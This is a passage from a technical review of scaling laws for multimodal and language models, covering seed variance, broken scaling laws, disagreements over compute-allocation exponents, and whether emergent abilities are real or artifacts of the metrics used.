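Other text-only studies also find that averages vary less across seeds than the individual results behind them. *PolyPythias* (2025) used ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, but accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights differed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average benchmark scores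 between 54.0 and 54.5. But the estimated effect of an extra training stage on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have given the wrong sign.

The multimodal pre-training studies discussed here used at most a few seeds per setting. Their results suggest that average loss varies little between seeds, but they can't show whether scores on particular multimodal skills have a two-peaked distribution across seeds.

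### Breaks beyond the fitted data

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, argue for a limit on forecasting that would remain even if a developer could average over unlimited seeds. It rests on a formula that allows the slope of a scaling curve to change:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is a loss or another measure of performance, and x is the quantity that grows, such as data or model size. Each factor in the product adds one "break" at x = dᵢ, where the slope on logarithmic axes changes by cᵢ. A small fᵢ makes the break sharp.

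Caballero and colleagues prove that a simple power law, with or without a floor, can't represent a curve that changes direction or has an inflection point on ordinary axes. Their formula can, but with enough breaks it can fit almost any smooth curve, so extrapolation is a better test of it than goodness of fit. On an existing benchmark of scaling results, it extrapolated better than all four older formulas it was compared with on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks.

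To study the limit of forecasting, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than 1,000 seeds at each dataset size. The curve has a sharp break near 415 training examples, and they could extrapolate it accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720. When they repeated the fit with noise-free points generated from the fitted formula, they still needed points up to at least 415, so removing the noise lowered the requirement only as far as the break.

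They conclude that, if a break is sharp enough, even infinitely many runs below it would not allow a perfect forecast. This is too strong mathematically, because their formula leaves a trace of the break at smaller sizes, but detecting the trace of a sharp break can take an impractical number of runs. With c = 1 and f = 0.1, the factor for the break is (1 + (x/d)^10)^(−0.1), which differs from one by about 0.01% at half the break size and by about one part in ten million at a quarter of it. If results varied by 0.3% between seeds, reducing the noise in the average to the size of that trace would take about 900 runs at half the break size and about a billion at a quarter.

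They also claim that nobody currently has a way to extrapolate past an additional sharp break that lies far beyond the fitted data. This follows from the formula. A factor with a very large d hardly changes the measured points, so no set of small runs can rule it out. But this does not show that such breaks exist in multimodal pre-training, or how common they are.

The argument also assumes that the forecaster has only points on the curve being forecast. But a forecaster can sometimes see signs of a coming break in another measurement before the curve shows it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would.

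### The "fractured multimodal scaling" proposition

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe multimodal scaling as fundamentally fragmented. Their proposition writes the joint loss as

L = λ·L_text + (1 − λ)·L_vision + Δ(N, D_text, D_vision)

where λ is a weight between zero and one and Δ is an interaction term. They add that the exponent for model size must lie between the exponents of text and vision.

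The equation yields no testable prediction because the proposition leaves Δ unspecified. Δ can take whatever value makes the equation match the observed joint loss. By contrast, Aghajanyan and colleagues gave their interaction term a specific form, with constants they could fit and use for forecasts.

The claim about the exponent is testable, but it does not follow from the equation. Mohsin and colleagues assume that each separate loss is a pure power law with no floor. With a minus sign that their definition omits, the joint exponent is then

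α_eff = [λ·L_text·α_text + (1 − λ)·L_vision·α_vision − ∂Δ/∂ln N]/L

Without Δ, the joint exponent is a weighted average of the two exponents and must lie between them, but Δ can move it outside that range. Suppose both exponents are 0.10, so that under the proposition the joint exponent must also be 0.10. If the two weighted losses add up to 2 and competition adds another 0.2 that shrinks as N^(−0.3), the joint exponent is (2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.3)/2.2, or about 0.118.

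Mohsin and colleagues support the proposition with a verbal account of modalities competing during training, but give no proof or experiment of their own. If their bound were correct, it would narrow the range of exponents a forecaster had to consider rather than make joint training unpredictable.

### Whether any of this is irreducible

Forecast error caused by a poor fit or a wrong formula is not "irreducible". A break in the scaling curve beyond the data can make a forecast wrong, but it need not involve chance, and a developer who trains past it will find it.

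The best candidate for a random outcome is the result of a single run near a threshold, such as an NLVR2 run with 4,000 pairs. Even there, the developer chooses the seed, and the same seed gives the same model on hardware that repeats every calculation exactly. The result is random only in the sense that nobody knows how to find it with less computation than training the model takes. The chance of failure also depends on the recipe. According to the fitted distribution, it falls from 84% with 1,000 pairs to 3% with 16,000.

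The randomness can therefore reasonably be called irreducible for the outcome of one run under a fixed recipe, but not for joint training in general. The measured spread in average loss between seeds is too small to limit forecasts much, but nobody has measured the spread for particular skills in large multimodal models. A developer who can afford only one large run will find it hard to tell an unlucky seed from a mistaken forecast.

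## Whether the measured exponents agree across studies

To plan a large run from small ones, a developer needs the allocation exponent a, which describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model size is 1,000^a times as large. The table lists published values of a and the corresponding values of 1,000^a. Models labeled "sparse" are mixtures of experts.

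| Study and model | Loss measured on | a | Growth of best model with 1,000× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, dense | Text | 0.46 | 24× |
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | Text, with or without images as input | 0.526 | 38× |
| Shukor and colleagues, sparse | The same | 0.361 | 12× |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Text | 0.47 | 26× |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Image generation | 0.37 | 13× |
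| Tong and colleagues, sparse | Text | 0.41 | 17× |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse | Image generation | 0.36 | 12× |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, sparse | Text | 0.50 | 32× |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, sparse | Images and their captions | 0.50 | 32× |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, sparse | Audio, partly with text | 0.62 | 72× |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse | Text | about 0.65 | 89× |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse | Text in multimodal data | 0.622 to 0.686 | 73× to 114× |

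Text exponents for dense models agree well, ranging from 0.46 to 0.53, and the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.51 falls within that range. The spread is smaller than the bootstrap standard deviation of 0.088 that Shukor and colleagues found for their own exponent. Text exponents for sparse models disagree, ranging from 0.36 to 0.65. For audio, Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that extra compute should go mostly into model size, but SODA, an earlier study of dense audio models that they cite, found an exponent of 0.37, which implies that it should go mostly into data.

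Because the exponents differ, a developer who uses the wrong one wastes compute. Suppose two developers start from the same well-chosen small model and raise compute 1,000-fold. With a = 0.526, the first trains a model 38 times larger on 26 times as many tokens. With a = 0.37, the second trains a model 13 times larger on 78 times as many. If the dense law of Shukor and colleagues is correct, the smaller model's reducible loss is about 6% higher, and matching the larger model's loss would take about 43% more compute. The penalty is modest for a threefold error in size because loss changes slowly near the optimum.

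### Separate optima for text and images

Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, found the clearest difference between modalities. Their models learn text by predicting the next token and images by removing noise. SigLIP 2, a pre-trained image encoder that stays fixed, turns each picture into 256 lists of numbers that describe its content. The main network starts from random weights and learns to remove noise that the researchers add to these lists. A separate decoder then turns the result into pixels.

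Equal-compute curves fitted separately to the loss on held-out web text and the denoising error on held-out images give different best splits of compute between model size and data. For text, the best model size grew as C^0.47 and the best token count as C^0.53, where C is compute, which is close to the Chinchilla rule. For images, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63, so as compute grows, the best model size grows more slowly than it does for text and the best amount of data grows faster.

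A joint model has only one size, so Tong and colleagues asked how much data each modality needs at a given size. If N grows as C^a and D as C^b, then D grows as N^(b/a):

Text: D ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) ≈ N^1.13

Images: D ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) ≈ N^1.70

The ratio of image tokens to text tokens therefore grows as N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57. It rises by a factor of 100^0.57 ≈ 14 from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and by a factor of 1,000^0.57 ≈ 51 from 1 billion to 1 trillion. Both factors are relative to the ratio at 1 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model does not necessarily need 51 image tokens for every text token.

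Tong and colleagues conclude that a large dense model must either see too few images or spend too much compute on text. The conflict looks milder at equal compute, where the ratio of the best token counts for images and text grows only as C^(0.63 − 0.53) = C^0.10, which doubles it over a 1,000-fold rise in compute. The ratio of the best model sizes also doubles. If the two sizes started out equal, using their geometric mean after that rise would increase each reducible loss by only about 1%, assuming loss exponents similar to those in other multimodal studies.

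The 51-fold figure is also a very long extrapolation. Tong and colleagues report results only up to 10^21 operations. Under their exponents, raising the best model size from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters takes about 2.4 million times the compute for text and 130 million times for images. Over that range, small errors in the exponents change the result substantially. If the image exponent were 0.39 instead of 0.37, the 51-fold increase would be about 20-fold, and if it were 0.35, about 150-fold.

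At 10^21 operations, text modeling and image generation showed little sign of conflict. The dense joint model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model, and it scored better on image generation than a model trained only for that task.

### How sparsity narrows the gap

In their sparse models, which have 16 times as many experts as each token uses, Tong and colleagues found exponents of 0.41 for text and 0.36 for images. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, and the ratio of image to text tokens grows as about N^0.34, where N now counts active parameters. The ratio therefore rises about 5-fold from 1 billion to 100 billion active parameters, and about 10-fold from 1 billion to 1 trillion. Nearly all of the change comes from text, whose optimal token count now grows faster, while images need almost as much data as before.

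Tong and colleagues attribute this to the different needs of each modality. Text benefits from many parameters, and a sparse model can add them with little extra compute, which leaves more compute for data. In one of their sparse models, the router did dedicate more experts to text than to images, even though a training penalty encouraged it to use all experts equally.

But this explanation is incomplete. If every model has 16 times as many experts as it uses, the best active size could be smaller by the same factor at every budget, which would leave the exponent unchanged. For a = β/(α+β) to fall, α has to rise relative to β, so loss must fall faster with model size, relative to data, than it did in dense models.

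The fits by Shukor and colleagues show this pattern. Their α is 0.710 in sparse models, more than twice its value in dense ones, while β is only slightly larger. Both studies that trained dense and sparse models therefore found that sparsity lowers a, the exponent for predicting text. The drop was 0.06 for Tong and colleagues and 0.165 for Shukor and colleagues, even though Shukor and colleagues used a less sparse design, with one of eight experts active. An error in α could explain much of the difference. If α in their sparse models were 0.5, a would be 0.43, close to the 0.41 that Tong and colleagues found.

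Tong and colleagues suggest that even sparser models could narrow the gap further. This is untested, because they fitted exponents only for dense models and one level of sparsity. They also raised the number of experts from 32 to 1,008 while keeping 1.5 billion parameters active. Both text and image generation improved, but an experiment at one active size can't show how the best size changes with compute. Even with the smaller gap, the sparse joint model did worse on web text than a sparse text-only model at 10^21 operations, with a perplexity of 12.3 against 12.0.

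### Differences that come from definitions

Many differences in method don't affect the exponent a. Multiplying every value of N, D or C by the same constant shifts the fitted line on logarithmic axes but doesn't change its slope. Counting total instead of active parameters therefore doesn't change a if the ratio between them is the same at every size. Wu and colleagues count only the compute spent on one kind of data, but this doesn't change a either, because that data's share is fixed within each mixture. Changing the unit of loss doesn't move the optimum, since the model with the lowest loss also has the lowest perplexity.

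How parameters are counted affects the measured exponent when the ratio between the counts changes with model size, as it does in the models of Khandelwal and colleagues. Their three vocabularies have about 266,000 entries in total, and each entry has one list of numbers, called an embedding, for input and another for output. Based on the published model dimensions, these embeddings make up about 45% of all parameters in the smallest model but only 13% in the largest. Total parameters grow 18-fold across the series, while active parameters without embeddings grow 28-fold.

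Wu and colleagues count active parameters without embeddings. Under that definition, the text exponent of Khandelwal and colleagues rises from 0.50 to roughly 0.54, which closes about a quarter of the gap to 0.65, and the audio exponent rises from 0.62 to about 0.65. Pearce and Song found a similar effect when they reconciled the two classic scaling laws for text.

The training recipe may explain some of the remaining gap. Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, or about 17 billion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, four of their six models would finish training before this warm-up ended. At a small budget, the larger models have seen the fewest tokens and are earliest in the warm-up, so they look worse than they would with a shorter one. This would make the best model size look too small at low budgets, and so make the estimated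 exponent *a* too high. The size of the effect depends on how many of these early readings the fit included.

### What the loss measures

Multimodal studies also differ in what they score. Shukor and colleagues and Wu and colleagues score only text, so their exponents do not apply to generating images. On this measure, Shukor and colleagues' dense models had similar exponents for image captions (0.520) and plain text (0.525).

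Khandelwal and colleagues use an image loss that combines understanding and generation. When they refitted the scaling law for each task, they kept α and β fixed, so the two tasks necessarily share one allocation exponent, and the study can't show whether generation needs relatively more data. The exponent is also less settled than the table suggests, since the values of α and β in the paper's appendix imply 0.47.

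An image usually takes many more tokens than its caption, so this mixed loss probably reflects mostly image generation. If so, its exponent of 0.47 to 0.50 conflicts with the 0.37 of Tong and colleagues. One possible reason is the training objective, since one study trains its models to predict discrete image tokens and the other trains them to remove noise. Another is that Tong and colleagues encode images with the last layer of SigLIP 2, which keeps the content of a picture but loses fine detail. The two studies also differ in data and in the design of their experts, so the comparison can't isolate a cause.

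The gap between the text and image exponents in Tong and colleagues' study is better evidence of a real difference. Both exponents come from jointly trained models with the same parameter count and training recipe, so neither can explain the gap. But the result covers only one way of encoding and generating images, and no other study in the table has reproduced it. The difference in audio exponents is harder to interpret. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest it may come from their sparse architecture or their carefully filtered data, which may carry more information per token.

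### What should carry over

In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) examine, among other questions, whether data quality can change an exponent. They distinguish between changes that keep all the information in the data and changes that destroy some of it. In their theory, a reversible re-encoding leaves α, β and the irreducible loss unchanged. When they reversibly scrambled text, image and speech inputs, they got nearly the same scaling curves as before.

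The claim about irreducible loss is sound, because an ideal predictor could undo the re-encoding first. But the claim about exponents also assumes that a real network can learn to undo the re-encoding about as easily as it learned the original task. Encryption is also a reversible re-encoding, yet a network trained on well-encrypted text would learn almost nothing. The result therefore supports using the same exponents for simple re-encodings of the same data, but not for any two tokenizers.

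For changes that lose information, Han and colleagues use the quantity ρ, the share of the information about the target that survives. Their law is

L = A/N^α + (B/D^β)·ρ^(−ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

The factor ρ^(−ν) increases the amount of data a model needs, and the last term raises the irreducible loss. The constants ν, κ and μ depend mainly on the kind of damage. For a fixed compute budget, the best model size is proportional to ρ^(ν/(α+β)). If ν = 0.19, the estimate for predicting text, and α + β = 0.636, as in the dense multimodal law, losing half the information makes the best model about 19% smaller.

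This factor is the same at every budget, so under the law, worse data changes the best model size but not the exponent a. But when Han and colleagues added noise to hospital records used to predict deaths, the fitted β fell from 0.284 at ρ = 0.75 to 0.193 at ρ = 0.25. If α were 0.3 throughout, a would fall from 0.49 to 0.39, a change as large as the gap between text and images in dense models.

The law can't produce this fall, because its data term shrinks as D^(−β) with the same β at any fixed ρ. The paper nevertheless lists predicted values of β that fall along with the measured ones, without explaining how they follow from the formula. These predictions are off by 1% to 6%, although the abstract gives errors within 3%. Data quality could therefore still explain part of the disagreement over audio.

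Han and colleagues do not extend the theory from one modality to another. They see no natural transformation that turns text into images, and they think the losses on the two probably can't be compared. Their results give no reason to expect the exponent measured on text to hold for images.

Developers of models with a separate image encoder also have to choose the encoder's size. In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) combined language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion, and measured the loss on image captions. With a 600-million-parameter encoder, the loss kept falling steadily as the language model grew, but enlarging the encoder for a language model of a given size helped less and less.

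The study defined the best encoder as the smallest one for which doubling its size would lower the loss by less than 1% of the loss with the 75-million-parameter encoder. On logarithmic axes, this best size rose in a straight line with the size of the language model, so developers would do better to enlarge both together than to reuse one encoder at every scale. The exact slope is much less certain, because the line rests on three language models and the encoder sizes tested were a factor of two apart.

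The slope may not apply to native multimodal models either, because Tian and colleagues started from pre-trained language models. In their comparison, a model trained from scratch needed more than ten times as much data to reach a similar loss.

Their finding comes from captioning, but if it also holds for image generation, the image exponent measured by Tong and colleagues may be too low. Tong and colleagues used the same fixed encoder throughout, and if the encoder limited the larger networks, extra parameters would have helped images less. They also trained models directly on raw pixels, without an encoder, and repeating the scaling experiment with that design would show whether the gap between text and images remains.

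## Whether the jumps are in the model or in the measurement

Fitted exponents are useful only for quantities that change smoothly with scale, and benchmark scores often seem not to. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether sudden rises in these scores reflect sudden changes in the models or only the scoring method. The dispute began with text-only models, but it also affects how to interpret the pairing threshold and BAGEL's late gains in image editing.

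### Abilities that small models seem to lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2×10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 operations. On the knowledge test MMLU, models trained with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5×10^23 did much better.

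A model's own developers can misread a flat scaling curve. GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models that scored near chance. They still considered this explanation incomplete, because simple classification tasks showed jumps too, and because the loss could not be used to predict the scale at which the score would start to rise.

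### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a quantitative argument. Suppose an answer takes m steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent. If only a fully correct answer counts, the success rate is p^m. For a task with ten steps:

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step (nats) | Average number of wrong steps | All ten steps right |
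|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% |

When a problem takes ten correct steps, raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the success rate from 35% to 90%. Small test sets make the rise look even more sudden. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per step solves about one problem in a thousand, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions.

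How abrupt the rise looks also depends on how fast the loss per step falls. Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that it falls as a power of model size, −ln p = (c/N)^x, which gives

success rate = exp(−m·(c/N)^x)

Changing m has the same effect as changing c, so a longer task moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. Going from 10% to 90% success always requires the loss per step to fall by a factor of 22. With x = 0.34, close to Chinchilla's exponent for parameters, that takes about 8,700 times as many parameters. For the rise to fit within a tenfold increase in size, x would have to be about 1.3. All-or-nothing scoring can explain a sharp jump only if the loss on that task falls much faster than the average pre-training loss usually does.

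To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers. But the largest model was 26 times the size of the next one, so these tests can't rule out a sharper change between those two sizes.

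"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench. More than 92% involved one of two metrics, exact string match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability. This share depends partly on how often BIG-Bench uses each metric. In a more direct test on LaMDA's published outputs, tasks that showed a jump in the multiple-choice grade improved gradually on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

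Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt changes. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, on small photographs. As the networks grew, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a fixed threshold rose sharply. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on single images, but seemed to improve suddenly when scored on getting every image in a sequence right. Convolutional networks, an older design for images, showed the same pattern on handwritten digits.

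The vision experiments prove that scoring alone can produce an apparent jump, but not that it produced any particular jump reported elsewhere. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. An all-or-nothing score is reasonable for someone who needs a correct sum, since a sum with one wrong digit is of little use to them, but it is a poor guide to progress while most answers are still wrong.

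### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints of text models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. The Brier score had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results, but here it stayed flat, as did accuracy and the probability of the correct choice, until the pre-training loss fell below a certain value. All three then improved. However, the change looks more sudden plotted against loss than it would against compute, because each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last.

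Architecture can also impose a strict limit. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Wei and colleagues had suggested that multi-step reasoning might have a similar requirement. The retrieval result is a good counterexample to the idea that every jump is a measurement artifact, but the task is artificial, and it is unclear how often depth is the limiting factor in large models.

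The interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds two-peaked distributions of results across random seeds to this evidence.

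### From skill frequencies to a power law

A smooth loss curve doesn't settle the dispute, because many small jumps can add up to one, as in the quantization model introduced earlier. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derived its power law from how often examples require each skill. They assume that the share of examples that require the k-th most common skill is

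p_k = k^(−1−s)/ζ(1+s)

where s is a positive constant and ζ(1+s) makes the shares add up to one. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, its effect on the average loss is proportional to p_k. Models then learn the most common skills first, and the reducible loss after n skills falls as n^(−s), by the same sum as before.

Two further assumptions connect the number of skills n to model size and data. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss exponent for parameters is α = s. If a model must see a skill in τ examples to learn it, the rarest skill it learns satisfies D·p_n = τ. Then n grows as D^(1/(1+s)), and the loss exponent for data is β = s/(1+s).

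The simplest version of the theory predicts that the data exponent β is always smaller than the parameter exponent α. In the dense multimodal law of Shukor and colleagues, β is larger (0.335, against 0.301 for α). To match this β, α would have to be about 0.50, two bootstrap standard deviations above their estimate. The corrected Chinchilla fit also has β slightly above α. The theory accounts for the shape of the curves but not for these exponents, perhaps because real skills differ in how many parameters and examples they need.

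Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 tasks. For each task, a network had to report whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Task frequencies followed a power law with s = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different point for each task, while the average loss fell roughly as a power law in network size, data and training time.

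Michaud and colleagues have weaker evidence from language models. They measured the loss of Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it fell gradually over several sizes. They suggest that predicting the tokens with gradual improvement depends on several skills. That may be right, but it is hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve.

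### A model that can be solved exactly

The quantization model assumes that skills appear abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived this behavior from the way networks train. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters, a simple stand-in for a network with two layers. As a share of its full strength, skill k grows as

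r_k(T) = 1/(1 + (1/r₀ − 1)·e^(−v·p_k·T))

where T is training time, r₀ is the strength at the start and v is a constant that includes the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve. While both parameters are small, each slows the growth of the other. As they grow, they speed each other up, until the skill nears full strength.

The rise is fast but not instantaneous. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, going from 10% to 90% takes about two thirds as long as reaching 50%. A skill half as frequent takes twice as long at every stage. Adding up the losses for all skills gives power laws with exponents s for parameters, s/(1+s) for both data and training time, and s/(2+s) for compute. The compute exponent equals αβ/(α+β) with α = s and β = s/(1+s).

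Nam and colleagues compared the model with a real two-layer network that learned five odd-or-even tasks, with s = 0.6. For training time, amount of data and network size separately, they set one constant by training a network on a single task, then predicted when the network would learn each of the five. The constant for data was 800 examples per task, so the network should learn the most frequent task once the dataset has about 1,350 examples in total, and the rarest at about 17,700.

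The predictions were close, with some systematic differences. The real network took longer to finish learning each skill, and its skills appeared more abruptly as data increased. Results for network size varied considerably between runs, because a network sometimes learned a rarer skill instead of a more frequent one. In a transformer, which was tested only for training time, the time at which each skill appeared grew as k^(1+s), as predicted.

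The loss here is a squared error, so an all-or-nothing score can't have caused the jumps. The jumps are also predictable if the frequency of each skill is known. That requirement is the main obstacle to using the method on real data, because developers have no agreed list of skills, let alone their frequencies. The model also treats skills as independent, while many multimodal tasks combine several.

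### A transition in a small language model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change in ordinary text prediction. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, for up to 600 epochs with five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

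The training and validation losses fell smoothly, but around epochs 230 to 250 several statistics of the generated text changed together. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell. Hong and Hong also counted correct words in windows of 21 words and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is one for random, independent events that occur at a low rate. It fell from about one to well below one for correct words and rose towards one for incorrect words. They interpret these changes as an internal reorganization, and argue that scoring can't explain them because their measures are continuous.

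That argument is weak, because all these measures depend on an all-or-nothing label. A word with one wrong letter counts as incorrect, just like an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit. The change in the variance ratio also has a simpler explanation. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window of 21 has mean 21q and variance 21q(1−q). The ratio of variance to mean is then 1−q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones, even if the model improves gradually.

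This doesn't explain some of the results, such as why the ratio for correct words briefly returned towards one during the transition. But Schaeffer and colleagues would expect a smooth loss alongside a jump in a score based on exact matches. The timing is also less precise than the headline range suggests, since the growth in correct vocabulary sped up between epochs 250 and 400. The study covers one architecture and one small dataset, and the change occurs within training runs, so it provides no evidence of a jump across model sizes.

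### The pairing threshold

The threshold in paired data is a much better candidate for a real jump. Ma and Narayanan measured it in cross-entropy, separately for each digit of the label. A model that gave even slightly more probability to the right sum would have had a lower loss, yet below the threshold the loss stayed at chance, so an all-or-nothing metric can't explain the delay. They found the same delay when they repeated the analysis with accuracy.

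Compounding errors are also an unlikely explanation. To get the sum right, a model has to recognize two digits and add them, so small improvements in recognition could multiply into a large improvement in the sum. But with 128,000 pictures and 128,000 recordings, the models were already about 90% accurate on the other three digits, the most that the deliberate errors in the labels allow, so they could presumably recognize the digits but had not learned to combine them.

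By contrast, accuracy on visual question answering (VQA) rose from 37% to 42% with the first 4,000 pairs and then steadily to 49% with full pairing. An all-or-nothing score does not delay the measured gains when the underlying improvement is gradual and the task is easy enough for partial success to show.

However, cross-entropy measures only a model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that changes in behavior and in internal mechanisms can follow different patterns. The network might make gradual progress towards combining the inputs before this affects its answers. If researchers could measure this progress, they might be able to forecast the threshold from runs that do not reach it.

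### What would decide the BAGEL case

The scoring method could still explain part of the rise in BAGEL's intelligent editing score. GPT-4o grades each edited image from 0 to 2 based on whether it fulfills the request, stays consistent with the original and shows relevant knowledge. If full marks require doing well on all three, gradual gains on each can multiply into a faster rise in the score. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics might create false signs of emergence but consider this unlikely, citing sample images from different checkpoints.

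The same objection applies to some of these samples. BAGEL learned to spell "hello" and "BAGEL" correctly inside images somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5 trillion training tokens. Both words have five letters, so if accuracy per letter rose from 0.70 to 0.95, the share of correct spellings would rise from 17% to 77%.

The score also depends on whether the model reasons in text before producing the image. The finished BAGEL scored 44.9 on intelligent editing without this step and 55.3 with it. Deng and colleagues tested the earlier checkpoints only without it, so those models may have been more capable than their scores suggest.

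Researchers who still have the checkpoints could settle, without new training, whether the jumps come from the scoring. Each item in IntelligentBench comes with a reference image of a good edit. For every checkpoint, they could add the same noise to the reference image and to the unedited original, give the model the edit request, and measure how accurately it removes the noise from each. They should measure accuracy only where the two images differ, since most of the picture usually stays the same. They should also use the same resolution and noise levels for every checkpoint, because the developers changed both during training.

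If the model's preference for the correct edit grew steadily from early in training, much of the apparent emergence would come from the 0-to-2 scale. The change would be in the model if the preference stayed flat until about 3 trillion tokens and then rose. Each item would need more than one reference image, because some requests have several good answers. Researchers would still need to apply the same test to a second training run with the first-stage settings to tell whether longer training or the new data mixture caused a late rise.

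## Whether loss predicts performance on multimodal tasks

A developer who can forecast the loss of a large run must still predict how well the model will do tasks such as reading a chart or answering a question about a photograph. The usual method is to extend a scaling law from small runs to predict the loss, then fit a curve of benchmark score against loss on existing models and read off the score at the predicted loss. Researchers have tested this second step on dozens of tasks for language models, with mixed results, but have hardly tested it for native multimodal models.

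### How errors build up

A common choice for the second step is a logistic curve:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can add to it, L₀ is the loss at which the model gains half of a, and k sets how steep the curve is. Near L₀, a small error in the loss shifts the predicted score by a·k/4 times that error.

Suppose scores run from 25% to 85% and k is 20 per nat, so that most of the rise happens within about 0.2 nats. An error of 0.01 nats in the predicted loss then shifts the predicted score by about 3 points. Shukor and colleagues predicted the loss of their held-out 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.55% on average. On a loss of 2.5 nats, that is an error of 0.014 nats, or about 4 points of score. An error of 2.5%, like the one Khandelwal and colleagues made on text, would shift the score by about 17 points.

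The curve that maps loss to task performance adds its own error to that of the loss forecast. If the curve is typically off by 3 points and the error in the loss forecast typically shifts the predicted score by 4, the combined error is about 5 points, provided the two are independent. When the loss is far above L₀, the model still performs at chance, so errors in the loss forecast hardly affect the predicted score.

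Developers can avoid the intermediate step by fitting scores to compute directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple did this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) for text models with up to 17 billion parameters. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks and extrapolated better than the two-step method. However, they tested it on only two data mixtures, and when the mixture changes, developers can't use what they learn about the loss to update a direct law.

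### Regular scaling on 18 of 46 language tasks

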